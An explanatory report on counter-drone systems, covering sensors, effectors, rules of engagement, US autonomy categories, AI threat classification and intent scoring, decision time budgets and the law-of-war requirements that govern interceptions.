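# Counter-drone engagement with AI threat classification: rules of engagement and recorded authorisation

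## Small drones, the means of stopping them and the vocabulary of engagement

A counter-drone system finds a small unmanned aircraft, tracks it, estimates what it is and how dangerous it may be, and provides a means of stopping it. Armies use these systems in war, and in peacetime the systems protect military bases and large public events. US law enforcement agencies led counter-drone work at the 2026 World Cup, according to *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from drones* (Nieberg, 2026). Software does much of the finding and estimating, and it increasingly uses machine learning, in which programs learn to recognise patterns from examples. A US military handbook of July 2026 treats AI as a tool for sorting and flagging sensor data but leaves people to choose what to engage, according to *Small Drones, Big Problems* (Inside Unmanned Systems).

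A small drone, or simply a drone where no other size is given, is an unmanned aircraft light enough for one or two people to carry. According to the same handbook, it typically flies 100 to 500 feet above the ground at 20 to 45 miles per hour, for 15 to 40 minutes. The Iranian Shahed-136, which flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target, is much larger.

### Why small drones strain air defence

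Engineers built most air-defence radars to find jets and missiles. To keep the display readable, these radars discard echoes from anything that stands still or moves slowly, including a hovering quadcopter (a drone with four rotors). An operator can lower the threshold, but then the screen fills with false returns and the crew has more work, as Watling and Bronk (2024) report in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the London defence institute RUSI. Much of their evidence comes from their own observation of exercises and of the war in Ukraine, so it is first-hand but hard for anyone else to check. Radars also pick up small, low aircraft only at short range, so covering a long front takes more radars than most armies can afford.

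Defenders have fired missiles costing millions of dollars at drones, which no army can afford to do for long. Ukraine ran so short of interceptors that it could no longer routinely use them against Russian reconnaissance drones. Watling and Bronk, watching Ukraine's tracking systems in August 2023, saw between 1,000 and 1,300 of these light drones a day over Ukrainian positions.

Determining who owns a drone is harder, because hobbyists, police officers, soldiers and attackers can all buy the same quadcopter. The US Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, warns that friendly and enemy forces may fly the same aircraft. Crewed military aircraft carry a transponder that replies in code to a coded signal, but most quadcopters lack the lift or battery power for one. A headquarters cannot keep a reliable list of friendly drones either,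 because too many units launch too many of them. In northern Israel in March 2024, one of the RUSI researchers found troops shooting down any drone that flew over them, including their own.

### What each sensor can tell

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. The echo is weaker evidence of what the object is. Others can also detect the radar's transmissions, typically from 1.5 times the radar's own range. Passive radars avoid this detection by using reflections of television, Wi-Fi and other signals already in the air.

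A radio-frequency sensor detects the link between a drone and its operator. The pattern of the signal can reveal the drone's type and location without anyone reading the message, and may also lead to the operator. C-UAS Hub's *JIATF 401 publishes guide on counter-drone sensors and privacy protections* calls this pattern a "signal fingerprint", a phrase taken from the US task force for drone defence. A drone on a stored route may transmit very little, which leaves the sensor little to detect.

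Visible-light and infrared cameras come closest to showing what a drone carries, because quadcopters usually carry their load on the outside. They need a clear line of sight and have a fairly short range, and fog, rain and dust quickly degrade their images. Birds and lighting effects cause false detections.

Microphones pick up the noise of a drone's motors and propellers. Microphones are cheap and emit nothing, and Watling and Bronk rate classification by sound as highly reliable, though they publish no error rates. A single microphone gives only the drone's direction, while several together can fix its position, but too slowly to aim a gun.

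Counter-drone systems combine different types of sensor. A microphone or radio sensor gives a rough bearing, then a camera with a laser rangefinder turns towards it and finds the precise position needed to aim a weapon. The result is a track, a running estimate of where one object is and how it is moving, which does not establish who owns the object.

### Effectors and what they endanger

An effector is whatever stops the drone. Types of effector differ in how reversible their effects are and in who else they harm.

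| Effector | How it works | Reversible? | What else it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link jammer | Drowns the control signal in noise | Often: many drones fly back to base, some crash | Friendly radios and drones |
| Navigation jammer or spoofer | Blocks satellite positioning or supplies a false position | Partly: the signal returns, the drone may not | Other satellite navigation nearby, including that of aircraft |
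| Takeover signal | Seizes control and lands the drone | Yes, if the landing succeeds | Little, if the drone obeys |
| Dazzling laser | Blinds the camera | Yes at low power; high power destroys the camera | Eyes and cameras along the beam |
| Net | Entangles the drone | Sometimes: the drone may survive | People under a falling drone |
| Gun | Hits the drone with bullets or shell fragments | No | People under wreckage and stray rounds |
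| Interceptor drone or missile | Rams the drone or explodes beside it | No | People below, crewed aircraft nearby |
| High-energy laser | Burns through the airframe | No | Aircraft beyond the target, people below |
| High-power microwave | Disables electronics within a cone | No | Friendly electronics in the cone, people below |

Jamming is often the gentle option, but a jammed drone can still fall on someone, and the side effects can reach far. Watling and Bronk witnessed two such cases in March 2024. During a US exercise, a counter-drone system classified the troops' personal radios as drones and cut off a squadron's communications. In an operation that same month, electronic protection against drones knocked out the system that shows commanders where their own units are, across an entire division's front, and soldiers went back to paper maps. Jamming may also fail outright against a drone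 that needs no control link, a limitation that Huijgen and Janssens (2021) stress in *The Juridical Landscape of Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a legal analysis for a NATO-accredited centre.

Physical destruction carries the greatest risk to bystanders, and the July 2026 handbook makes it the last resort. The US Army teaches soldiers with rifles and machine guns to put as many bullets as possible into the drone's path. That may be reasonable in an empty valley, but over a town the bullets that miss can hit bystanders. The wreck may also hold live explosives, so the manual tells units to call a bomb-disposal team when they suspect a payload. More expensive weapons also have limits. The common shoulder-fired missiles home in on heat, and a small electric drone gives off too little. Lasers are precise, but the beam carries on well past the target. Close to an airfield, guns, missiles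 and jammers all need coordination with military and civil air traffic control.

### The orders that govern force

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that state when, where, against what and on whose authority a force may use its weapons. A base's rules might let the guard commander jam any drone inside the fence but allow only the base commander to authorise gunfire.

US rules permit force in self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack, such as a quadcopter dropping a grenade on a checkpoint. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, such as a quadcopter diving towards the checkpoint with a grenade slung underneath. A drone that only watches is a harder case, because its video may bring artillery fire a few minutes later, and the law has separate tests for it.

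In the US Army's usage, positive identification means identifying an aircraft by its observed characteristics, such as its appearance, its emissions or its transponder's reply. For example, a camera image might match a drone to a model and markings that only one side uses. Procedural identification relies instead on the aircraft's position, altitude and heading, and the time of its flight. A drone flying in a corridor reserved for friendly flights, at the scheduled hour, is identified as friendly. The Army prefers positive identification and expects units to combine the two methods.

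A weapons control status is a standing order on how freely air-defence weapons may fire. A commander can set it separately for different weapons, blocks of airspace or kinds of aircraft, so the same unit may be free to fire at drones while it holds fire against helicopters. The three settings lead to different results for one and the same quadcopter, approaching a unit with its owner unknown:

- Weapons free: the unit may engage it, because nobody has positively identified it as friendly.
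- Weapons tight: the unit must leave it alone until someone identifies it as hostile.
- Weapons hold: the unit may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.

Moving from weapons tight to weapons free reverses the burden of proof. That may affect only a handful of tracks when the targets are jets, but most drones carry no transponder, so it could determine whether nearly every drone in the air may be engaged. Read literally, the 2023 wording of weapons free also makes no exception for neutral aircraft, such as a journalist's quadcopter, so any protection for them has to come from the rules of engagement and the law of war. The Army issued a newer edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*, so the wording may have changed.

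### Who picks the target

The US military classifies weapons by how much of the targeting they do themselves. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a soldier on a base taps one track on a screen, and a gun turret aims and fires at that track only. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. In that case, the turret engages the incoming drones in its own order, and the soldier halts it if something looks wrong. A weapon that acts alone does the same with nobody in a position to intervene. The official definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes the supervised kind.

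The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, a ship's gun against missiles and aircraft, is an established example of automatic defence. It runs the whole process from surveillance to destruction and selects its own next target. Huijgen and Janssens find this tolerable at sea, where few civilians are present and the gun fires at the last possible moment. The same machine over populated land would have to tell civilian objects from military ones and judge whether the likely harm was excessive. They doubt that software can do this outside simple, predictable settings.

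A weapon's category depends on its operating procedure as well as its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company says an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. If the procedure no longer required that decision, the same aircraft would move up a category.

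A weapon's category affects who must approve it. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attack, if they select only "materiel targets" (equipment, not people). It also exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to such targets. A drone has nobody aboard, so these exemptions would seem to cover a supervised anti-drone gun on a base and some unsupervised jammers. Both would still need testing, and both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the US government has deliberately left open. In 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the exemptions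 may change.

### What it is, whose it is, what it will do

Classification assigns a track to a type, such as bird, balloon, quadcopter or fixed-wing drone. Identification establishes whose aircraft it is and labels it friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. Threat evaluation estimates what the aircraft is likely to do and how dangerous that would be.

Anyone who recognises the type of a crewed warplane, such as a Russian Su-35 fighter over a battlefield, can usually make a fair guess at its owner and its task. This is harder with drones, Watling and Bronk argue, because the task of many models depends on what someone has attached to them, and their shapes are generic and change often. They look at behaviour instead. A drone that hovers and transmits steadily is probably observing, while one that transmits constantly on a fixed, low course is probably a piloted attack drone on its way to a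 target. Such behaviour is a useful clue to a drone's purpose but not to its ownership, since a police quadcopter above a football crowd also hovers and transmits.

Any combination of answers is possible. A hobbyist's quadcopter that drifts into the path of a landing airliner is neutral but very dangerous, while an enemy quadcopter filming an empty field is hostile but, for the moment, nearly harmless. A classifier that labels each "quadcopter, 97 per cent" is right both times, but the 97 per cent measures only confidence about the type of aircraft.

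The US Army defines identification as telling friend from foe, but also expects it to establish the drone's make and model. Watling and Bronk include the likely threat under classification and use "discrimination" for determining who owns the drone. A manufacturer that promises its system "identifies" drones could therefore mean that it determines whose they are, what model they are, or what threat they are likely to pose.

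Officials sometimes cannot determine for weeks what is flying, who is flying it or why. In December 2023, unknown drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, and the Air Force had to relocate its F-22 fighters before officials could answer these questions.

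## The steps from detection to an intercept recommendation

Unlike the officials at Langley, a crew defending a base against one approaching drone may have only about a minute for sensors, software and people to complete a dozen steps. *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)* (Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues, 2018) gives an unusually complete public description of these steps. It is a student project from the US Naval Postgraduate School, old for this field, and its software existed only as a simulation. But it includes its rules in full, which manufacturers rarely publish.

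The table follows one drone through a typical system. Real products merge some of the steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the software does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Echoes, radio signals, sound, images | A contact at a point or on a bearing | Filters out clutter | A new symbol or an alert |
| Track formation | Successive contacts | A track with course and speed | Links readings, predicts the next position | A moving symbol |
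| Sensor fusion | Readings from several sensors | One track per object | Matches readings of the same object | One symbol instead of three |
| Classification | Motion, echo, sound, picture | A type and a confidence figure | Compares the track with known examples | "Possible drone", later "probable quadcopter" |
| Identification | Transponder replies, flight plans, broadcast identity | Friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown | Searches for a match | A label the operator can change |
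| Threat evaluation | Type, speed, heading, distance, protected assets | A threat score or level | Estimates destination and likely harm | A score or warning |
| Ranking | Scores of all tracks | An ordered list | Sorts, and sorts again as tracks move | The most urgent track on top |
| Choice of effector | Ranked tracks, state of each effector | A pairing of drone and effector | Excludes unsuitable effectors | Available effectors, safety alerts |
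| Recommendation | The pairing, limits set under the ROE | A proposal to engage, watch or drop the track | Issues the proposal once conditions hold | A prompt, ideally with a deadline |
| Authorisation | The proposal and the person's own knowledge | Yes, no or wait | Holds the effector until approval | The prompt and the camera picture |
| Engagement | Approval and a live track | A shot, launch or jamming signal | Aims or guides | The effector's status |
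| Assessment | Sensor readings afterwards | Stopped, missed or unclear | Checks the track for changes | A track that ends, falls or flies on |

The operator follows all this in a command-and-control program. The U.S. Air Force's operator qualifications include training on two such programs, Medusa and Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control. The Pentagon's drone-defence task force has since licensed a common program for the whole military, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*.

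In practice, the steps don't strictly follow the order in the table. In the design by Bullard and colleagues, the system responds to a radar contact by immediately pointing the camera and the radio sensor along the same bearing, and it uses their findings to update the drone's type and threat level while the drone is still flying. If there are more contacts than cameras, the software has to rank the tracks before it has properly classified them.

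### From an echo to a labelled track

Software commonly builds a track from successive radar echoes with a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will be next and corrects the prediction with each new reading. If a drone was at 1,500 m and a second later at 1,475 m, the filter predicts about 1,450 m for the next second. If the reading is then 1,440 m, the new estimate falls between the two, closer to the prediction if the sensor is noisy. The display may be much cruder. According to the US Army, some systems show only a heat map, a line of bearing or the quadrant of sky that holds the drone.

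Fusion then combines the different sensors' detections. *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this with an ordinary camera and an infrared one. Software can merge the two images pixel by pixel and look for drones in the merged image, or search each image separately and combine the detections. Radar helps either way, because its distance and speed readings narrow down where in the image a drone can be. Watling and Bronk think the war in Ukraine has already produced most of the signature data needed for good filtering software.

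Dempster's rule, a standard method for combining evidence, can give a misleading result when classifiers disagree strongly. Suppose one classifier gives a track 99 per cent bird and 1 per cent balloon, and another gives it 99 per cent quadcopter and 1 per cent balloon. The rule multiplies the values for answers that agree, discards the conflicting combinations and scales what is left to total 1. The classifiers overlap only on balloon, so its combined value of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 is scaled up to 1. The operator would see "balloon" reported as certain, although each classifier gave it only 1 per cent.

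A later variant, Yager's rule, moves the conflicting belief to "could be anything", which avoids false certainty but gives the operator little to act on. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, instead move it to a smaller set of candidates. In the example, that set might be "bird or quadcopter", which a camera could tell apart. They built the method for fighter pilots and tested it on eight kinds of target, using data they generated themselves. The method identified the right type 88 per cent of the time.

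To identify a drone as friendly, the software checks for a reply from a military transponder, then for a friendly flight plan that fits the track. Brigades distribute these plans over their command networks, but some smaller units lack the terminals and depend on what a higher headquarters passes down. If the plan is out of date, a friendly drone shows up as unknown. The United States also requires most civilian drones to broadcast an identification number and a position under a scheme called Remote ID. A matching broadcast may help to clear a hobbyist, but a missing one proves little because careless owners also fail to comply.

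The software in the 2018 design relied only on transponder replies. It classified anything that gave a valid reply as "friend" and left the operator to identify "neutral" by sight. Since few small drones carry a transponder, the software could clear hardly any of them.

### Turning a track into a threat score

The simplest score is time to arrival, the distance to the protected asset divided by the closing speed. Closing speed counts only motion towards the asset, so a drone flying at 20 m/s, 60 degrees off the direct line, closes at 10 m/s. Bullard and colleagues rank tracks in roughly this way. They put any non-friendly track whose path would cross or end inside the defended perimeter at the top, and order these tracks by earliest expected impact.

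Ranking drones only by time to arrival ignores the damage they could do. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) models damage as proportional to the value of the target zone and the drone's explosive power. For example, one drone might be 50 seconds from a vehicle park valued at 2 and carry one unit of explosive, while another is 80 seconds from a fuel store valued at 8 and carries two units. The first is more urgent, but the second could do eight times the damage (16 against 2). In the paper, software learns by trial and error in simulation which drone each effector should engage first. The simulated drones fly fixed paths and never react to the defence, which makes the problem easier than a real attack.

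Somebody also has to supply the 2 and the 8. In the US Army, a brigade's staff lists the assets to protect, ordered by how critical and vulnerable each one is and how likely an attack on it seems. The software's ranking therefore includes a command judgement made before any drone appeared.

Other schemes add up weighted factors. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) combines target type, speed, range, altitude, angle of approach and intent, and sets their weights by comparing the factors in pairs. In its simulation, a nearby cargo aircraft that intends to attack ranks as a greater threat than a distant Su-27 fighter, which seems right. But the simulation also has A-10 attack aircraft flying at Mach 2.5, several times their real top speed, so the scheme's structure is more useful than its numbers.

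*DroneShield-AI* (2026) publishes a formula short enough to work through:

T = 0.35R + 0.25A + 0.30V + 0.10C

T runs from 0 to 1. C stands for context, while R, A and V appear to stand for radio, acoustic and visual evidence. For example, a drone might have a strong radio signal (0.8), a faint sound (0.4), a clear picture (0.9) and a middling context score (0.5). The weighted terms are then 0.28, 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so T is 0.70. This is in the "critical" band, from 0.65 to 0.85, for which the paper prescribes an emergency protocol and immediate response units. If fog cut the visual score to 0.2, T would drop to 0.49, in the "high" band, where the response is an alert and a recommendation to jam.

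If R, A and V do mean sensor evidence, most of this "threat score" measures how sure the system is that a drone is there, so fog could lower the score without making the drone any less dangerous. Distance, heading and the protected asset could affect the score only through context, which has a weight of one tenth. A police quadcopter in plain view would score nearly as high as an attacker. The paper provides for adjusting the weights after confirmed incidents, but the score would still combine certainty and danger, which an operator needs to see as two separate figures.

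### Inferring intent with language models

Intent is the hardest input to supply. Bhutia and colleagues use fixed rules to infer it from the target's type and its motion relative to the pilot's own aircraft, and sort tracks into hostile, non-hostile and suspicious. If new evidence departs too far from the old, the software stops averaging the two and starts afresh, which makes sense for an aircraft that loiters and then suddenly dives. The method matched the intended label 93 per cent of the time on the same generated data. "Hostile" here describes a pattern of flight, and a legal finding of hostile intent would need more than that.

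Multimodal language models, which take in text and images and reply in words, are a more flexible method. Lei and colleagues propose a system in which sensors first produce a structured description of the drone's payload and motion. A written prompt adds the surroundings, prior knowledge, the rules of engagement and the commander's "tactical preferences". The model then returns a probable intent and a suggested response.

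Older intent classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels and mostly need complete data in a fixed format. A language model can work with incomplete data and use facts that no sensor measures. It could, for example, connect a drone hovering over the gate with a fuel convoy due in ten minutes. It can also give its reasons in a sentence, which an operator can check against the camera image.

So far, this approach has mostly been shown in demonstrations. Lei and colleagues tested their system in AirSim, a flight simulator, with the model running in the cloud. Much of the earlier research they review also used simulators or wargame data. Their scenario pits friendly drones against enemy ones, so the model did not have to determine who owned each drone, which is often the hardest question over a city. If a cautious commander and an aggressive one enter different tactical preferences, the system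 may also assign different intents to the same flight, and the operator cannot tell how much of the estimate is based on the drone itself. It would be safer to leave preferences out of the estimate of intent and apply them only when choosing the response.

### From a ranked track to a recommendation

The 2018 rules show how a recommendation comes about. Suppose a quadcopter is 700 m from a forward base and closes at 20 m/s on a steady course, with its radio link active. The software recommends an engagement only if four conditions hold:

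1. The aircraft has not answered the military transponder signal.
2. It is man-made, because a radio or sound detection matches the track or the radar has formed a valid image of it.
3. It is unmanned, judging by its size or its sound.
4. It has crossed a boundary set under the rules of engagement, here a cylinder of airspace over the base.

The quadcopter meets all four once it is inside the cylinder, and the software looks for an effector. It pairs a missile with a drone at least half a mile away (about 800 m) that is either closing faster than 100 mph or changing course by more than five degrees. It pairs a net with a nearer drone that is slower or holds its course, and a jammer with a near, slow drone that is changing course and transmitting. The software pairs this quadcopter with the net.

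That is a strange choice at 700 m, since the same report notes that net guns have a short reach. The report presents the thresholds as values for users to replace, but replacing them would not be enough to fix the rules. At 900 m the same quadcopter would be too slow and steady for the missile and too far away for the net or jammer, so the software would propose nothing until the quadcopter came closer. Such gaps are easy to find in printed rules, but testers would have to search for them case by case in a learned model.

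Every pairing also has to pass a safety check. A pairing fails if a friendly aircraft is within 500 yards or a neutral one within 1,000, or if wreckage or stray rounds could land in an area that is not clear. A journalist's quadcopter nearby would therefore block all three effectors, including the jammer. For conditions on the ground, the software relies on settings that someone entered earlier, so it can warn of a school but not of a class that has just walked onto the field. The operator therefore still has to do the live check.

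Bullard and colleagues ran five simulated cases, and the software worked as they had designed it to. The simulation treated straight flight as man-made and irregular flight as a bird, so it would have classified a gliding gull as a drone. The runs confirm that the logic connects properly but provide very little evidence of how it would perform outdoors.

With many drones and few effectors, assigning effectors to drones becomes the difficult part. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) tested this by removing parts of a simulated defence one at a time. When a greedy rule, which takes the best-looking match at each moment, replaced the full assignment method, the chance of getting through an attack without a breach fell to 7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 12). No other removal had as large an effect, and removing the module that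 forecast risk made little difference to that chance in the same conditions.

A recommendation can be for something other than shooting the drone down. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* reports that the US handbook of July 2026 sets out the order detect, deny, disrupt, defeat and discipline, and describes shooting a drone down as often the least valuable outcome. Covering a parked aircraft can defeat a camera drone without touching the drone. The 2018 software could propose only to attack, keep watching or drop the track.

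### What people still do by hand

Army doctrine divides the human decision into whether to engage and by what means. In the 2018 design, the software proposes an answer to both, and the operator checks the rules of engagement and the danger to bystanders before approving. During the engagement, other sensors and weapons keep following the drone in case the first attempt fails. A jamming crew keeps transmitting until the drone can no longer operate. Assessing the result can be hard because a track may vanish when the drone crashes or when the sensors lose it.

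Grigoraș and Mușat (2025), of Romania's Land Forces Academy, complain in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that much of this work remains manual even in advanced systems. They report that operators must examine each radar track themselves and activate a defensive system separately for each hostile one, while also monitoring friendly aircraft, selecting the effector and coordinating the wider battle. They name the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control among the systems that still depend on this manual work. While the operator deals with one drone, the rest of a swarm may get through.

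Grigoraș and Mușat want AI to find hostile tracks and help identify them, with a person making the final decision on identity. Once the person confirms the targets, the system would choose the response and carry it out against several drones at once, under supervision. They would accept full autonomy where the effector poses minimal risk or the threat is severe. They argue that a human still exercises judgement, but earlier, when confirming the target.

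The complaint about workload is convincing. The promised gains are less so, because the article reports no trials, timings or error rates, and its claim that automated interception would be "completely free of human error" ignores the errors that people build into software. Confirming a target early also doesn't account for where the drone goes next. A drone that was hostile over a field is still hostile 30 seconds later over a crowded road, but the case for shooting it down has changed.

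Manual work also continues after the drone has gone. Staff at some US bases have logged sightings in a spreadsheet and turned them into a slide for the commander every day, according to Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*. Air Mobility Command wants to know whether each drone is "careless, clueless, or criminal", which requires comparing flights across weeks and bases. One such analysis took an outside agency two months. This account comes from the head of Base Operations, which has an Air Force contract to automate the work and therefore a commercial interest in promoting it. Better records would not save a crew time during an approach, but the crew could use them to see whether the same drone had flown past harmlessly before.

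### A time budget

The time left for a person to decide is the drone's flight time to the keep-out line minus the time the other steps take. If the drone is detected 2,000 m from the asset and the line is 300 m from it, a drone flying at 25 m/s covers the 1,700 m between them in 68 seconds. As an illustration, suppose tracking takes 5 seconds, classification 5, camera confirmation 15 and the interceptor's flight 25. These steps total 50 seconds, which leaves 18 for the decision. At 34 m/s, the drone reaches the line in 50 seconds, which leaves no time for a decision. At 50 m/s, it arrives in 34 seconds, so the sequence cannot finish in time even if the person decides instantly.

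Some steps can overlap. Once a rough track exists, the camera can turn towards the drone while other software is still classifying it. In the 2018 design, classification and threat evaluation run in parallel. Staff can check effectors, flight plans and the ground below before any drone appears. An interceptor drone can take off before anyone has authorised an attack, as long as the crew can call it back.

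| Arrangement | Left for the decision at 25 m/s | Left for the decision at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in sequence | 18 seconds | None: 16 seconds short |
| Camera turns during classification | 23 seconds | None: 11 seconds short |
| Recallable interceptor also launches as soon as a track exists | 48 seconds | 14 seconds |

Early launch makes the largest difference, but it sends an aircraft towards an object that nobody has confirmed. A missile can be launched early only if its crew can abort it in flight. A jammer needs no flight time, so it would give the same margins as early launch, less the seconds it takes to work. Two steps cannot overlap with those before them, because the person cannot properly decide before seeing the evidence the decision depends on, and nobody can assess an engagement before it happens.

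The detection range of 2,000 m is somewhat generous for a small quadcopter. Bullard and colleagues reproduce test results in which a portable radar detected a DJI Phantom at 1.7 to 1.8 km and a Cessna at more than 6 km. Detection at 1,750 m would cut the 18 seconds to 8. The speed of 25 m/s, however, is a little above the typical speed in the 2026 handbook, while 50 m/s is close to the 100-knot limit of the Army's lightest class. Keeping the full 18 seconds against a drone flying at 50 m/s, with every step in sequence, would require detection at 3,700 m.

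None of these figures allows for a miss. A second interceptor would need another 25 seconds of flight, plus the time the crew takes to notice that the first has missed. In the basic case at 25 m/s, even an instant decision leaves only 18 seconds after the first interceptor arrives, so the crew would need a faster effector for the second attempt or a second interceptor already in the air.

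## What rules of engagement and the law of war require

A decision may allow only 18 seconds, so lawyers and commanders have to do most of the legal work before any drone appears. Huijgen and Janssens divide the law into a legal basis, which determines whether a state may use force at all, and a legal regime, which governs where, how and against whom it can be used. A state may use force abroad in self-defence, under a mandate from the UN Security Council, or at the request of the territory's government. In an armed conflict, the regime is mainly the law of war, also called international humanitarian law.

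Rules of engagement turn both into orders that a crew can apply. They can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what it forbids. For example, a commander may forbid all gunfire near a town, even though the law would sometimes allow it.

### What the drone does and whose it is

US rules give troops two grounds for shooting down a drone. They may act in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent, which they judge by the drone's behaviour. Once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may also attack its people and equipment, including drones, as soon as they identify them, without waiting for threatening behaviour.

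Each ground for engagement therefore depends on a different step of the chain. In self-defence the crew relies on threat evaluation, and a wrong estimate of intent can get a harmless drone shot down. Against a declared hostile force the crew relies on identification, and the dangerous mistake is mislabelling who owns the drone. A classifier output of "quadcopter, 97 per cent" is not enough for either, because it gives the type of drone but not its owner or the operator's intent.

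Whether a drone belongs to a declared hostile force matters most when the drone is only being used for surveillance. Suppose a quadcopter hovers 700 m from a base and films it. If it belongs to a declared hostile force, the crew may shoot it down as military equipment, even if it poses no immediate danger. If nobody knows whose it is, the crew needs evidence that its operator has hostile intent, and filming alone is rarely enough. The evidence is much stronger if shells landed minutes after a similar drone appeared on each of the last three days.

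Self-defence also limits force to what the threat makes necessary. If a jammer would reliably turn the quadcopter back in time, a burst of gunfire across a road is hard to justify.

Whichever ground applies in an armed conflict, an operator who works from sensor data must be able to verify to a reasonable level of certainty that the target is military, according to Huijgen and Janssens. This requirement is in tension with the "weapons free" setting, which lets a unit engage drones of unknown ownership. Over a front line where no civilians fly, a drone that isn't friendly is probably the enemy's, but over a city it could belong to journalists, aid workers or police, who all fly the same quadcopters. A commander who orders weapons free is therefore also judging who else might be in the air.

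### Distinction, precaution and proportionality

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks, counts violence in defence as an attack, so its rules also cover a crew defending itself against a drone. The United States never ratified the treaty, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. The drone has no pilot aboard, but an interception can still harm people on the ground, crewed aircraft nearby and drones that belong to someone outside the conflict.

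Distinction means attacking only military targets. It protects civilian objects as well as civilians, so deliberately shooting down an aid agency's drone full of vaccines is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt. A crew that reasonably mistakes the drone for an attacker is judged differently, because the law assesses the decision on the information available at the time. That assessment depends largely on what the screen showed and what the crew could have checked.

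Precaution means taking every feasible measure to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. (Huijgen and Janssens state this duty correctly, but they introduce it through the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury, a separate rule that mainly protects fighters.) What is feasible depends on the time available. A crew with 18 seconds can look at the camera picture and choose a net over a gun, but a crew with no time to spare has only the precautions that someone took earlier, such as a list of aid flights or sectors where guns may not fire.

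Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an attack drone will cross a block of flats on its way to a barracks. If a gun hits it over the flats, the warhead may explode there, and the interception will have saved soldiers by moving the explosion onto civilians. At 25 m/s, the drone needs only 8 seconds to cross 200 m of housing. If the crew can wait that long and still stop the drone before it reaches the barracks, precaution requires it to wait. If it can't, someone has to judge whether the likely deaths in the flats would be excessive.

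Software offers little help with that judgement. The threat scores in the previous section estimate the harm the drone would do, but proportionality also requires an estimate of the harm the interception would do. The military advantage is even harder to calculate because, as Huijgen and Janssens point out, it can extend well beyond the engagement. Destroying one camera drone may gain almost nothing, or it may save the only bridge a division can use.

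Lawyers also use "proportionality" for the limit on self-defence described above. That limit compares the force used with the threat, whereas the law-of-war rule compares civilian harm with military advantage. A machine-gun burst at an armed quadcopter could meet the self-defence limit and still break the law-of-war rule if the bullets come down in a crowded market.

Even counter-drone methods that fire nothing can endanger crewed aircraft and neutral drones. A navigation jammer may stop a quadcopter but also mislead an ambulance helicopter, and the defenders have to weigh that risk as they would the risk from falling wreckage. Most aid drones lack military transponders, so their safety depends on the defenders knowing their routes in advance.

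The table maps each requirement onto the chain.

| Requirement | Main step | What a person must establish | What software can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile act or hostile intent | Threat evaluation | The drone is attacking or about to attack | Course, speed, distance, a picture of the load |
| Declared hostile force | Identification | The drone belongs to that force | Transponder replies, flight-plan matches, model and markings |
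| Distinction | Classification and identification | The target is military, with reasonable certainty | The evidence behind each label |
| Precaution | Choice of effector, and planning beforehand | No other feasible option would do the job with less danger to civilians | Effectors in range, aircraft nearby, known hazards below |
| Proportionality | Authorisation | Civilian harm would not be excessive | A forecast of where wreckage and rounds will land |
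| Duty to break off | Engagement | Nothing new makes the attack unlawful | A live track and a working abort command |

The last row matters when an interceptor is 25 seconds from its target. If the camera shows a red cross on the target drone's side ten seconds later, the crew has to call the interceptor back.

### Peacekeepers as a public example

Most rules of engagement are secret, so UN peacekeeping is a useful public example. In July 2025 the United Nations published counter-drone guidelines that classify drones by type and features. Its later paper on counter-drone capabilities for its missions (United Nations, 2026) refers to those guidelines and covers Class I drones, which are the micro, mini and small ones.

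Peacekeepers are not normally a party to the conflict around them, so they usually have no declared hostile force. They may use force to defend themselves and their mandate, so whether they may engage a drone depends on what it is doing. The United Nations paper lists intelligence gathering, direct and indirect attacks, smuggling, disruption of air operations and propaganda as uses of drones against UN missions. It cites cases from Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and, more recently, deaths in the UN mission in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim.

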